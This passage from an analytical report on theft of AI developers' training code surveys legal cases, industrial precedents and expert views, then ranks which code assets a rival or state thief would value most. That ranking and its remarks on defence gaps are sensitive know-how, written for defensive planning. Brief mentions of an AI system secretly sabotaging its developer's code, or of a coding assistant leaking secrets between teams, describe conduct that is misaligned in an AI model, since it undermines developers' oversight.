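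A developer runs its training code on its own cluster and sells access only to the finished model, so outsiders see only what the model writes. Published weights reveal a little more, but they don't contain the training code. One setting in the smaller Apertus model's configuration is 1.1 × 10⁻⁴, and no one could find that number by searching the model's weights. A company that stole the setting could end up with practically the same model as one that found it through its own experiments.

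Similar methods are also weak evidence of theft, because competitors read the same papers and use the same public frameworks. Those frameworks can add a published technique within weeks, as happened with DAPO. A thief can also have AI agents rewrite the stolen code, which removes the matching lines an expert would look for. AI agents rewrote Claude Code within hours of its leak.

WeRide's argument about speed is weaker in a field where everybody is moving fast. Suppose the owner of some stolen code thinks there is a 10% chance that a certain rival has used it, and the rival then makes a sudden advance. These invented figures show how much the advance should change the owner's mind:

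| Share of companies with stolen code that make such an advance | Share of honest companies that do | Chance that the rival used the code |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1% | 85% |
| 60% | 40% | 14% |

The first row resembles WeRide's case, where an honest company could hardly have progressed so quickly. The second row is closer to the situation with language models, where most leading developers release something much better every few months.

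An expert can prove that a company used stolen code without understanding the company's model, but needs to find the code in its repository or the code's settings in the records of a training run. Another difficulty that Beck Reed Riden emphasizes, that even the people who build AI models can't explain how they work, therefore matters less than its article suggests. It is a real obstacle when the owner also has to show how much the code helped, because even the defendant might not know unless it had trained the same model without the stolen part. Researchers run such ablations on small models, but few companies would repeat a frontier training run to settle a lawsuit.

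The useful evidence is therefore inside the defendant's systems, in old versions of the code, experiment logs and messages between engineers. An owner normally gets access to these only through discovery, the stage at which each side must hand over relevant records. To reach discovery, the owner has to describe facts that make it plausible that the defendant used its secrets, which xAI couldn't do. WeRide's opponents destroyed their records, and Beck Reed Riden advises owners to demand early that a rival preserve its own. The firm also advises looking for clues in the rival's products, papers and patent applications before suing.

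Stolen data may be easier to trace than stolen code. A developer can plant distinctive made-up sentences in its training data, and a model trained on a stolen copy might repeat them. The developer could also fill its reinforcement learning tasks with fictional companies or file formats that exist nowhere else. A learning-rate schedule or a recovery rule leaves no such mark on the model.

### Which thefts reach a court

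Settlements and early arrests keep the most revealing cases out of the court record. Waymo and Uber settled after four days of trial, and Tesla and Cao settled without a trial. Settling lets the owner avoid discussing its secrets in court and lets the defendant avoid an adverse finding. An early arrest is even better for the owner, but if the FBI stops an engineer at the airport, the case can't show what his new employer would have done with the files.

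Suppose ten employees steal code. The authorities stop five of them before anyone can use it. The other five take it to new employers who use it, but only one of the owners finds out. The courts would then see six cases, only one of which would involve use of the stolen code, even though half of the thefts led to use.

Careless thieves may also be more likely to be caught. Google found out about Ding's company after he pitched it on stage in Beijing, with a slide claiming that he was one of fewer than ten people in the world who could build such a system. Waymo got its first clue about Uber's circuit board from a supplier's mistake. A company that quietly used stolen settings to train a model would give its rival no such clues.

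Another bias makes the stolen material look more valuable than it is. Owners and prosecutors have to convince a judge or jury that a theft matters, so they stress the number of files and what the owner spent developing them. Neither figure measures how much time the files would save a thief. Google invested a decade and millions of dollars, but Ding's documents would not necessarily have saved anyone else a decade of work. Similarly, Waymo's 14,000 files did not give Uber a car that could drive itself.

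The defendants are also a narrow group. All the thefts described here involved employees who were changing jobs or starting companies, and most of the recipients were startups or carmakers. Government hackers who stole a developer's codebase for a well-equipped laboratory in their own country would probably not be sued in civil court, and their government would be very unlikely to let a foreign court inspect the laboratory's training logs.

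## Industrial precedents: machine tools, turbine software and radio code

Few theft cases that reach court show a capable recipient using the stolen material. Four cases from other industries come closer, because each recipient already had its own factories or shipyards. The oldest case was an illegal sale rather than a theft.

### Milling machines for a Leningrad shipyard

In 1980 Tekmashimport, a Soviet trade organisation, sought machines that could cut large ship propellers. It approached Wako Koeki, a small Japanese trading firm with a Moscow office, which brought in the Toshiba Machine Company, a subsidiary of the electronics group Toshiba. In 1981 the parties agreed on the sale of four milling machines, each two storeys high and weighing over 220 tonnes. King's College London's *The Toshiba-Kongsberg case* (2014) puts the price at $17.4 million.

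Kongsberg Vaapenfabrikk, a state-owned Norwegian arms maker, supplied the numerical controllers (the computers that guide the cutters) and software for designing and making propellers. Toshiba Machine later sold four smaller machines for $10.7 million without Kongsberg's help.

The Soviet buyers insisted on Kongsberg's controllers, according to Tech Monitor, and probably knew them well. The Los Angeles Times' *Illegal Sales to Soviets Probed by Norway* reports that Norwegian police found French, British, Italian and West German firms had sold the Soviet Union 140 milling machines with Kongsberg controllers over ten years.

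Both deals broke the rules of CoCom, a committee through which the United States, Japan and most of NATO agreed on a list of technology to withhold from communist countries. *The Toshiba-Kongsberg Incident* (Wrubel, 1989) describes CoCom as a gentlemen's agreement with no treaty and no penalties for members. Each government handled its own enforcement. The list banned milling machines with more than two axes. An axis is one direction in which the controller can move or turn the cutter or the workpiece.

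Toshiba's large machines had nine axes and the smaller ones five, but its export application described a two-axis machine for an electric utility in Leningrad, and Japanese officials approved it. The Christian Science Monitor's *US ire grows as details of Toshiba Machine affair unfold* reports that Toshiba and Kongsberg altered the large machines before shipping them, and that Kongsberg's staff restored them in Leningrad.

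Kazuo Kumagai, who had run Wako Koeki's Moscow office, reported the sale. Japan's trade ministry investigated in early 1986 but closed the case after Toshiba Machine's employees lied and destroyed documents. The story reached the American press in March 1987. Within months, the president of Toshiba Machine and Toshiba's two top executives had resigned, and members of the US Congress had smashed a Toshiba radio in front of reporters.

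Japan barred Toshiba Machine from exporting to communist countries for a year, a ban that King's College London values at over $100 million. In March 1988 a Tokyo court fined the company 2 million yen, about $15,700, and gave two executives suspended prison sentences. The Los Angeles Times' *Toshiba Unit, 2 Executives Guilty in Export Case* reports that the time limit for prosecuting the machine sales had run out, so the convictions covered only parts and software that the company supplied afterwards.

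Norway closed Kongsberg's trading company and charged its manager. A US order, reproduced in the National Archives' *Executive Orders*, barred government agencies from buying from the Toshiba and Kongsberg companies for three years, with some exceptions.

### How a controller cuts a propeller blade

A propeller blade is a twisted surface that faces a slightly different way at every point. A two-axis machine can follow a curve on a flat plate, but it can't hold a cutter at the right angle to a surface like that. Three axes can put the cutter's tip anywhere in space, and two more can tilt it. The work goes roughly like this:

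1. A designer specifies the blade's cross-section at a series of distances from the hub, and software fits a smooth surface through them.
2. The software lays parallel tracks across the surface. If the cutter has a ball-shaped end of radius *R*, tracks a distance *s* apart leave ridges about *s*²/(8*R*) high.
3. At each point **p** on a track, the software finds the direction **n** at right angles to the surface. The centre of the ball has to be at **p** + *R***n**.
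4. The software converts each position and tilt into a setting for every axis.
5. The controller drives all the motors together from one setting to the next, constantly measuring where they are and correcting them.

With a 20-millimetre radius and tracks 4 millimetres apart, the ridges are 0.1 millimetres high. Reducing them to 0.01 millimetres requires tracks 1.26 millimetres apart and about three times as many passes.

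Without such a machine, skilled workers must grind the blade to its final shape by hand, repeatedly checking it against templates. Much of that skill is what Collins calls somatic knowledge, which nobody could have sent to Leningrad in a document. The controller makes most of this knowledge unnecessary and can repeat the same motions on every blade.

The controller guides the cutting, but a designer still has to choose the blade's shape. Kongsberg's software could help the designer draw it, but the blade's noise also depends on the hull in front of it, and somebody has to test that in water. Machinists still have to choose cutters and speeds, clamp a huge casting so that it doesn't bend, and notice when a cutter is wearing out.

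The sellers also helped with some of this, under contracts that included five years of service. Wrubel cites Japanese press reports that engineers from Japan and Norway made six trips over 18 months to install the large machines, and that Soviet engineers visited Japan four times to check them.

Kumagai, who interpreted for the installers, said two of the large machines went to the Baltic Shipyard and believed the other two went to a submarine yard nearby. In The Christian Science Monitor's *Japan disputes US view of damage done by Toshiba sale*, he describes Soviet technicians who watched the installation each day, repeated it at the other yard that night, and came back exhausted in the morning. King's College London places all the machines at the Baltic yard but notes that their location was later disputed. If Kumagai was right, the technicians were learning from the installers as well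 as from manuals.

### Did the machines make Soviet submarines quieter?

Navies find submarines mainly by listening for them. An unnamed Pentagon source told The Christian Science Monitor that the machines had saved the Soviet Union seven to ten years of propeller development, and that countering this would cost the United States $25 billion to $30 billion. Other estimates of the damage ran from $1 billion to $100 billion, a range wide enough to suggest that nobody had a good way to measure it.

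The main problem with the claim is timing. The Soviet Victor III submarine entered service in 1978, three years before the first Toshiba contract, and the head of the US Navy later testified that it was quieter than the Navy had expected. The next big improvement was the Akula, launched by mid-1984. Kumagai said the large machines weren't fully tested until that autumn, so the naval analyst Norman Polmar thought it "highly unlikely" that they had affected the Akula class. This argument isn't conclusive, because a shipyard can fit a new propeller after launch.

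An American official gave the opposite account in the Los Angeles Times' *Toshiba*, saying that the submarines became silent only after the Toshiba machines arrived. This is hard to reconcile with the testimony about the Victor III. Representative Duncan Hunter wrote in *Toshiba Sales and the Soviets* that the Defense Department estimated the Soviet Union could have been using such technology from 1981. If so, the technology must have come from other machines, because the sellers signed the first of these contracts only that year.

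Toshiba's employees said they also saw a French machine at the Baltic yard cutting a "very twisted propeller". The yard built only surface ships, and Wrubel reports that American officials came to think the nine-axis machines had made propellers for aircraft carriers and the five-axis machines had made propellers for submarines.

Propellers are also only one source of noise. Miasnikov's *The Future of Russia's Strategic Nuclear Forces* attributes the progress of the 1980s to much more accurate gears, shafts and propellers, and to active noise suppression. Specialists said that reducing errors in gear teeth from 0.1 to 0.01 millimetres cut the noise by 30 to 40 decibels, or a factor of 1,000 to 10,000 in power. Critics of the Toshiba sale alleged that it had made submarines twenty times quieter. A press article in the CIA's files mentions two other improvements, sound-absorbing hull coatings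 and smoother water flow.

The Walker spy ring is a different kind of explanation. John Walker, an American sailor, sold Navy secrets to the Soviet Union until his arrest in 1985. Soviet commanders learned from them how easily the US Navy could track their submarines. Rule (2013), in *The BELUGA Class Soviet SS and the Walker Spy Ring Impact*, sees Walker's influence in a Soviet decision to put quietness ahead of speed. The secrets may explain why the Soviet Navy wanted better propellers, but not how it was able to make them.

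*The Third Battle* (Cote, 2000) makes the most convincing case that the machines helped quieten Soviet submarines. The US Navy could still find the Victor III by the low tones its propeller blades made as they turned. Cote infers that Soviet engineers had already quietened the machinery inside the hull. The Toshiba machines could make curved, swept-back blades that weaken those tones, and he thinks the Akula combined such blades with quieter machinery.

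An invented example shows why the order matters. Suppose a submarine's gears give off 1,000 units of sound and its propeller 20. A propeller ten times quieter would reduce the total only from 1,020 to 1,002. If better gears were fitted first and gave off only 1 unit, the same propeller would reduce the total from 21 to 3.

The machines therefore can't have started the quieting, but they probably helped to finish it. The Soviet Union may have gained several years in propeller development, as the Pentagon source said, but less in submarines as a whole. It could use better propellers because its own engineers had spent years on the rest of the submarine. Despite his doubts about the Akula, Polmar expected the machines to give the Soviet Union good propellers faster and more cheaply in the long run.

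The purchase didn't end the need for foreign machines. C4ADS's *War Machine* (2024) counts Russia's reliance on foreign computer-controlled machine tools among the greatest vulnerabilities of its arms industry. A shipyard can make propellers with a milling machine for decades without learning how to build its replacement.

### Turbine code for turbines that already stood

Sinovel, China's largest wind turbine maker in early 2011, bought control electronics and software from American Superconductor (AMSC), a Massachusetts company. The software regulated the flow of power to the grid and kept a turbine running through brief drops in voltage. In March 2011 Sinovel began refusing AMSC's deliveries, when it already owed the company more than $100 million.

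US prosecutors said that Sinovel had recruited Dejan Karabasevic, an engineer at AMSC's Austrian subsidiary, who copied the source code that month and adapted it for Sinovel. By June, AMSC's staff had found a turbine in China running software that AMSC had never supplied. Sinovel could use the stolen code within about three months because it already had almost everything else it needed. Its turbines were standing with AMSC's electronics inside them, and it had Karabasevic, who knew the code. It was also easy to see whether a turbine stayed connected when the voltage dropped.

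An Austrian court convicted Karabasevic in 2011. An American jury convicted Sinovel in January 2018, and that July a judge fined the company $1.5 million, the legal maximum. Sinovel also agreed to pay AMSC $57.5 million in a settlement that licensed Sinovel to use some of the technology.

The judge put AMSC's losses at more than $550 million, but that figure is a poor measure of how much work the code saved. Most of it was lost revenue from hardware that Sinovel, AMSC's biggest customer, no longer wanted to buy. The code did not keep Sinovel out of financial trouble, and the company's shares left the Shanghai stock exchange in 2020.

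### Radio code and the engineers who knew it

Hytera, a Chinese radio maker, was struggling to develop a digital two-way radio when it hired three engineers from Motorola's Malaysian office in 2008. They brought thousands of Motorola's files, including source code. Hytera launched its digital radios in 2010, and a US appeals court later described them as functionally indistinguishable from Motorola's.

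Hytera already made and sold radios, so it had factories, customers and engineers. It still had to fit Motorola's code to its own product, which is harder than running AMSC's code on AMSC's electronics. The three engineers could tell their new colleagues which files mattered, the kind of help Naur's group B needed from group A.

In February 2020 a Chicago jury awarded Motorola $764.6 million. This included $73.6 million for research and development costs that Hytera had avoided, an unusually direct estimate of what a thief saved, although it covers the code, the documents and the engineers' help together. The judge removed the $73.6 million because Motorola was also receiving Hytera's profits, and the total fell to $543.7 million. In July 2024 the appeals court upheld the trade secret damages but ordered a new calculation of the copyright damages. Hytera pleaded guilty in January 2025 to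 conspiring to steal trade secrets.

### Process steps copied by hand

The know-how in the fourth case was mostly a recipe for making memory chips, which takes hundreds of steps, each with its own temperatures, gases and times. In December 2025, prosecutors in Seoul indicted ten people, including former Samsung staff, on charges of passing Samsung's technology to ChangXin Memory Technologies (CXMT), a Chinese memory chip maker founded in 2016.

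Prosecutors said Samsung had spent 1.6 trillion won, about $1.1 billion, developing the process. A Samsung researcher copied out several hundred steps by hand before he left for CXMT. CXMT also hired other people from Samsung, who checked the recipe and changed it to suit CXMT's equipment. In a related case, a Seoul court had already sentenced a former Samsung manager to seven years in prison in February 2025.

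The prosecutors say CXMT began mass-producing this class of chip in 2023. If they are right, the handwritten notes contained the results of a huge number of experiments, but CXMT still needed years of work, a factory and people who understood the steps. Its engineers must also have solved many problems that Samsung's notes didn't cover, so $1.1 billion is the most the notes could have saved in development costs, and the actual saving was probably much smaller.

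### What each recipient already had

| Recipient | What it already had | What it obtained | Who helped |
|---|---|---|---|
| Soviet shipyards | Submarine designs, quieter machinery, other Western machine tools | Milling machines, controllers, software | Japanese and Norwegian installers |
| Sinovel | Turbines with AMSC's electronics | Control software | An AMSC engineer |
| Hytera | A radio business | Source code and documents | Three Motorola engineers |
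| CXMT, by prosecutors' account | A chip factory | Handwritten process steps | Former Samsung staff |

Sinovel took about three months to turn what it acquired into a working product, and Hytera took two years. CXMT took several years, if the prosecutors' dates are right. Chips are harder to make than radios, so the figures aren't strictly comparable, but recipients that had to adapt more took longer. Sinovel had the same electronics as the owner, Hytera had a different radio, and CXMT had to adjust a long recipe to different equipment.

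An AI company that copied a rival's training code would be in Sinovel's position only if it had the same chips, network and supporting software as the rival. Even then, a trained model would be harder to check than a turbine. With different hardware, the company would be closer to Hytera or CXMT and would probably wait longer to benefit from the code.

The CXMT notes resemble a training configuration, since both are short compared with the trials that produced them. A developer that guards only its repositories would leave such know-how exposed, because an employee can copy a table of data proportions or a learning-rate schedule into a notebook. The Toshiba machines are more like model weights, because their owner can use them for years without being able to make better ones.

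In all four cases, every recipient had help from people who understood the code, machines or notes, so the cases don't show what these are worth on their own. Hackers who copied an AI developer's repository from abroad would have no such help unless they also hired some of the developer's engineers.

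## Expert judgement: which code is worth most to a thief

Court records and industrial history don't put a value on each part of an AI developer's codebase, so a developer choosing what to guard must rely partly on expert opinion. The fullest collection of expert opinion is RAND's July 2026 study of algorithmic insights. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues asked experts how insights get out and how developers could prevent this. They did not estimate how much harm any particular theft would do, and they left each developer to decide which insights deserve protection.

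### What RAND's experts could judge

Twenty experts took part, ten at a workshop in San Francisco in May 2025 and ten in writing. They rated how feasible each type of attack was for attackers with different resources, and how well various security measures would work. They worried most about people, including employees who accidentally reveal something in conversation.

Most of the experts worked in security. RAND lists four as specialists in security engineering, four in security leadership and three in human intelligence, but only one in AI research. Such a panel can judge how secrets leak, but is less able to judge whether a stolen data filter or a stolen kernel would save a rival more time.

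Brass-Gershovich and colleagues describe six properties of an insight. Four affect how exposed it is: its size, how many staff need it for their work, the places where it exists (code, documents, somebody's head), and whether outsiders can detect it from the finished product. The other two, transferability and shelf life, affect its value. Transferability is how easily the insight works with other models, chips or tasks. Shelf life is how long it stays useful before something better replaces it or somebody else discovers it.

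The Apertus team's trick of training its quality classifier on mediocre text, for example, is small and works on any chip, but outsiders could hardly detect it in the finished model.

Brass-Gershovich and colleagues see no strong link between an insight's strategic value and how easy it is to defend. Workshop participants pointed out that the attention mechanism, on which modern language models depend, could have leaked through an overheard phone call or a chat at a party. Lisa Thiergart, who leads the SL5 Task Force, an AI security project, similarly argues in her talk *Security* that algorithmic secrets are harder to protect than weights because a secret can be just a couple of lines of code.

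RAND also doesn't match particular defences to particular types of insight. A training recipe can exist as code, as a document and in its developers' memories, and a thief needs only one of these.

### Weights first, or secrets first?

RAND's earlier report, *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), by Nevo, Karpur and colleagues, dealt only with weights. Nevo gave his reasons in a podcast interview, *Sella Nevo on who’s trying to steal frontier AI models* (Rodriguez and Harris, 2024). Weights combine all of a model's expensive ingredients: compute, data and algorithmic improvements. He cited estimates of $78 million for training OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra, whereas running a large model usually cost less than half a cent per 1,000 tokens. A thief who has the weights can also train away the model's safeguards.

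Rodriguez asked Nevo whether stolen weights lose their value once a better model comes out. Nevo thought this mattered for competition between countries, although the thief might still gain years. But he worried most about someone using a stolen model to do something terrible, which they could still do after a better one came out.

This second argument doesn't apply to training code, because nobody can do much harm with it until they have trained a model. For anyone mainly worried about misuse by small groups, weights clearly come first. The order is less obvious for someone worried about a rival company or country, which could use the code to train many models.

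Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, argued in his 2024 essay series *Situational Awareness* that algorithmic secrets needed strong protection years before weights did. He wrote that GPT-4's weights would do little for China without the recipe behind them, while American companies were already developing the methods for much more powerful systems. He expected these secrets to be as valuable as having 10 to 100 times more compute.

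RAND's figures give a way to check this. Between 2012 and 2023, the compute needed to reach a given level of performance halved about every eight months. If that rate still holds, someone who steals everything a developer knows, and was *t* months behind in algorithms, gains as much as from multiplying their compute by 2^(*t*/8):

| Months behind | Equivalent increase in compute |
|---|---|
| 3 | 1.3 times |
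| 12 | 2.8 times |
| 27 | 10 times |
| 53 | 100 times |

Aschenbrenner's estimate therefore requires a lead of more than two years. He did expect American companies to be years ahead if they kept their secrets. But in Prime Intellect's speedrun experiments of August 2026, the Chinese model Kimi K3 did about as well as Claude Opus 5, though much worse than Fable 5. This is only one kind of task, but it suggests a lead well short of two years. Aschenbrenner could reply that the lead is small because the secrets leaked. He predicted in 2024 that key breakthroughs would reach China within 12 to 24 months, but a successful theft would probably stay secret, so it's hard to tell whether he was right.

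The two positions are closer than they look. Aschenbrenner also wanted companies to start preparing immediately to protect weights, because he thought the theft of a model able to do AI research would be the worst loss. By his reasoning, weights should rank higher as models get better at research. Nevo co-wrote the 2026 study, which treats protection for insights as an addition to protection for weights. Its example is a developer that defends its weights against standard operations by leading state hackers, but its insights only against opportunistic professionals.

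### Do secrets expire too soon to be worth guarding?

A third view is that most secrets go out of date too quickly to justify heavy protection. Aschenbrenner argues against unnamed people with similar views. Some of them think strict security would slow American companies down too much, and others think these companies could stay ahead by being faster, even if their secrets leaked. Participants in RAND's workshop similarly disagreed about whether the strictest measures were worthwhile, but RAND doesn't name those on either side.

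DeepSeek's behaviour fits this view, since it gives away kernels and inference code that a rival might otherwise want to steal. But DeepSeek may have other reasons, such as encouraging people to improve the software for Huawei's chips.

The view is right about some secrets. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues accept that some give an advantage for only weeks, and published techniques can spread as quickly as DAPO's did. But unexplained details can stay obscure for years even when the code is public, as PPO's did.

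A short shelf life also protects a developer only against a thief who comes once. If every trick in a codebase becomes common knowledge after three months, someone who copies the code once has an advantage for at most three months, but someone who copies it every week is never more than a week behind. Aschenbrenner quotes the investor Marc Andreessen, who says he assumes that China downloads American AI companies' research and code every night. If anything like this were true, even short-lived secrets would be worth a great deal to the thief. Developers whose secrets expire quickly therefore have more to gain from detecting intruders early than from making a single theft impossible.

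### Do current safety frameworks cover code?

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) mostly addresses the theft of model weights. For models that could automate AI research or help people make biological weapons, it recommends that developers make a strong case that theft of the weights won't make a catastrophe significantly more likely. Anthropic's earlier *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) also says the company's security standard is meant to protect weights.

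The newer policy covers code mainly to prevent sabotage. Anthropic recommends reviewing code and dividing up access to it so that an AI system can't secretly damage its developer's work. Some of its other plans would also help against code theft. It intends to keep central logs of all critical development work and have AI search them for security threats and suspicious behaviour by insiders. It also plans to remove sensitive details of its training methods from its public risk reports, so it evidently considers those methods worth protecting.

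The policy's focus on weights makes sense because its purpose is to prevent catastrophes, not commercial losses. But it doesn't address the risk that a state with a large cluster could use stolen code to train its own dangerous model, without any of the original developer's safeguards.

*SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026), a preliminary draft from the SL5 Task Force, goes further. SL5 is the highest of RAND's security levels, meant to protect against the most determined state attackers. The draft lists among the assets to protect any research and software that could help an adversary develop comparable models. It would keep all of this on a network with no outside connections, in specially built rooms.

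Within that network, weights get much stricter treatment than code. Weights stay in small enclaves that run only digitally signed code that has passed testing. Engineers write and try out their code in the wider network. Thiergart and colleagues also divide jobs into five sensitivity levels, based on each employee's access to the most capable models and to critical infrastructure. They don't mention access to training code as a criterion, although the detailed definitions are in a separate document. A co-author of the standard, posting online as luiscosio, says the levels cover training data, evaluation sets, agent software and deployment settings as well as weights.

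One of the enclaves' main defences, a physical limit on how fast data can leave, would do little to protect code. The limit is meant to make stealing weights impractically slow. If the limit were 4.2 kilobytes a second, the larger Apertus model's 132 gigabytes would take a year to extract. Five gigabytes of source code, about as much as hackers offered for sale from Mistral, would take two weeks, and a ten-kilobyte configuration file would take less than three seconds.

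The draft also lets developers choose whether their buildings should protect against theft of algorithms or only of weights and encryption keys. A developer could therefore meet a version of the physical requirements without planning for code theft.

### A ranking for two thieves

RAND names data-cleaning methods, attention kernels and techniques for distributed training as examples of insights, but doesn't rank them. The ranking below is our own inference from the evidence in earlier sections, and no expert panel has reviewed it.

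It considers two thieves. The first is a rival company that has experienced engineers, the same Nvidia chips as the developer, and its own software for all seven jobs. The second is a state that has large clusters of another maker's chips but few engineers who have trained a frontier model.

Scores run from 1 to 3, and a higher score means the item is more worth stealing. Where there are two scores, the first is for the rival and the second for the state. "Time saved" assumes that the thief can get the item working. Experiment logs here include the settings of each run.

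| Asset | Time saved | Fit with the thief's chips and staff | Lack of public substitutes | Shelf life | Total, rival | Total, state |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Experiment logs | 3 / 3 | 3 / 2 | 3 | 2 | 11 | 10 |
| Environments and graders | 3 / 2 | 3 / 3 | 2 | 2 | 10 | 9 |
| Data pipeline | 2 / 3 | 3 / 3 | 1 | 3 | 9 | 10 |
| Cluster orchestration | 1 / 3 | 2 / 2 | 2 | 2 | 7 | 9 |
| Training framework | 1 / 3 | 3 / 1 | 1 | 2 | 7 | 7 |
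| Evaluation harness | 1 / 1 | 3 / 3 | 2 | 1 | 7 | 7 |
| Kernels | 2 / 2 | 3 / 1 | 1 | 1 | 7 | 5 |

Logs rank first for the rival because it already has working code and mainly lacks the results of the developer's experiments, especially the failures. RAND's notes on how it sorted the experts' remarks also mention the importance of knowing what does not work. Logs are a little less useful to the state because some concern faults in Nvidia's chips or batch sizes that the state's own chips can't hold.

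The data pipeline ranks third for the rival, which already has a good one. It ranks joint first for the state because its rules work on any chip and don't take much expertise to apply.

Cluster orchestration also moves up, from joint last to joint third. The rival has its own recovery software, but the state needs such software badly if its chips are unreliable, and many of the rules would carry over.

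Kernels drop to last place for the state because it would have to rewrite most of them. The training framework saves the state more work than it saves the rival, but it is much harder to move to the state's chips, so its total is the same for both.

Environments score slightly lower for the state because the state may not yet have large-scale reinforcement learning working on its chips. The evaluation harness scores low for both thieves because many public ones exist and models soon become too capable for the tests to be useful.

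Small differences in these totals mean little, and another person could reasonably change several scores by a point. The top of the table is fairly stable, though. Logs and environments still come first for the rival, and logs and the data pipeline still come first for the state, if time saved is given double weight or the four scores are multiplied instead of added.

The scores are for the typical contents of each class, so one unpublished method, such as a better form of attention, could be worth more than everything else in the table.

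### What it costs to divide up the code

RAND's main recommendation is compartmentalisation, or splitting sensitive knowledge into separate groups so that nobody can reach all of it. A secret is less likely to leak when fewer people know it. If each of *n* people has an independent probability *p* of never leaking a secret, the chance that none of them does is *p*ⁿ. Nevo used this to argue that even 50 employees who are each 98% trustworthy are too many, since the chance of no leak is only about 36%. If each person were 99.9% trustworthy, the chance of no leak would be 95% for 50 people but only 14% for 2,000. Aschenbrenner thought that probably only dozens of people at a company needed the implementation details of any one breakthrough.

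Brass-Gershovich and colleagues describe how strictly a developer would have to divide its knowledge to stop increasingly capable attackers:

| Level | Attacker | How the developer divides its knowledge |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | An amateur with a few days and up to $1,000 | No division |
| 2 | A professional with several weeks and up to $10,000 | Teams informally share sensitive work only with colleagues who need it |
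| 3 | Ten professionals with several months and up to $1 million, or an insider | Named compartments with access lists and monitored transfers |
| 4 | 100 specialists with a year, up to $10 million and a state's help | Separate encryption keys for each compartment |
| 5 | 1,000 specialists with several years, up to $1 billion and a state's help | Separate staff and buildings for the most sensitive compartments |

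To show how this would affect daily work, they imagine a researcher, Dr. Chen, who is choosing training data and needs to know how the data affects a secret training recipe. At level 1, she opens the other team's repository and reads the recipe. At level 2, her manager asks the other team for a summary. At level 5, she doesn't know who works on the recipe. Two of the recipe's researchers write a summary, a security officer reviews it, and staff carry it to her building on a storage device.

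RAND doesn't estimate how long each of these exchanges would take, but the delays could add up. Dr. Chen might need ten answers, each of which leads to the next question. At one hour each, she might have them all in a day and a half, but at three days each, she would wait a month.

Less openness can also hide mistakes. In the Apertus team's failed run, the learning rate was too high and training data was missing. If the people who set the learning rate hadn't been allowed to see the data, they might have blamed the learning rate for the whole failure.

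Splitting the code into compartments would be hard at a company like OpenAI, which kept much of its work in one giant repository, according to a former engineer. RAND warns that a coding assistant with access to the whole codebase might reveal one team's secrets to another, so the compartments have to apply to AI agents too. But an agent that can see only part of the code can't check whether its changes will break the rest. At level 4, RAND would also bar engineers who work on sensitive insights from using coding assistants run by other companies. A leading developer could use its own models instead, but a smaller one could lose much of its programming speed.

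The experts agreed that strict measures were expensive, but disagreed about whether the benefits justified the cost for a particular organisation. Aschenbrenner thinks they do for a whole country, even if not for each company. He argues that it is better to do research at 90% of full speed and keep the results than to do it at full speed and lose everything. His comparison assumes that strict security prevents all theft and that weaker security prevents none.

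In a less extreme example, the gain and loss are closer. Suppose a theft would save a rival five months, and strict compartments for all code would cut the chance of theft from 30% to 10% a year. The compartments would deny the rival one month a year on average. If they slowed the developer's own work by 10%, it would lose 1.2 months a year. Applying them only to the most valuable fifth of its secrets would be clearly worthwhile if that denied the rival 0.7 months and delayed the developer by 0.2.

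This narrower approach suits secrets that few people need, such as the exact mixing proportions of the training data or the private part of a grader. Most engineers use the training framework every day, and it would be of limited value to either thief, so locking it down would disrupt their work for little benefit.

Experiment logs are the hardest case because they rank at or near the top for both thieves, but a developer's own researchers need them to avoid repeating each other's failures. A possible compromise is to let everyone search short summaries of past experiments and require permission to open the full records. METR's *How we protect confidential information* (2026) describes a working system of this general kind, with six levels of confidentiality from public to internally siloed. But METR is an evaluator that handles other companies' secrets, and it doesn't have to train a frontier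 model under those rules. The summaries would also reveal a lot, since a line such as "doubling the learning rate failed at full scale" contains most of what a rival would want to know.
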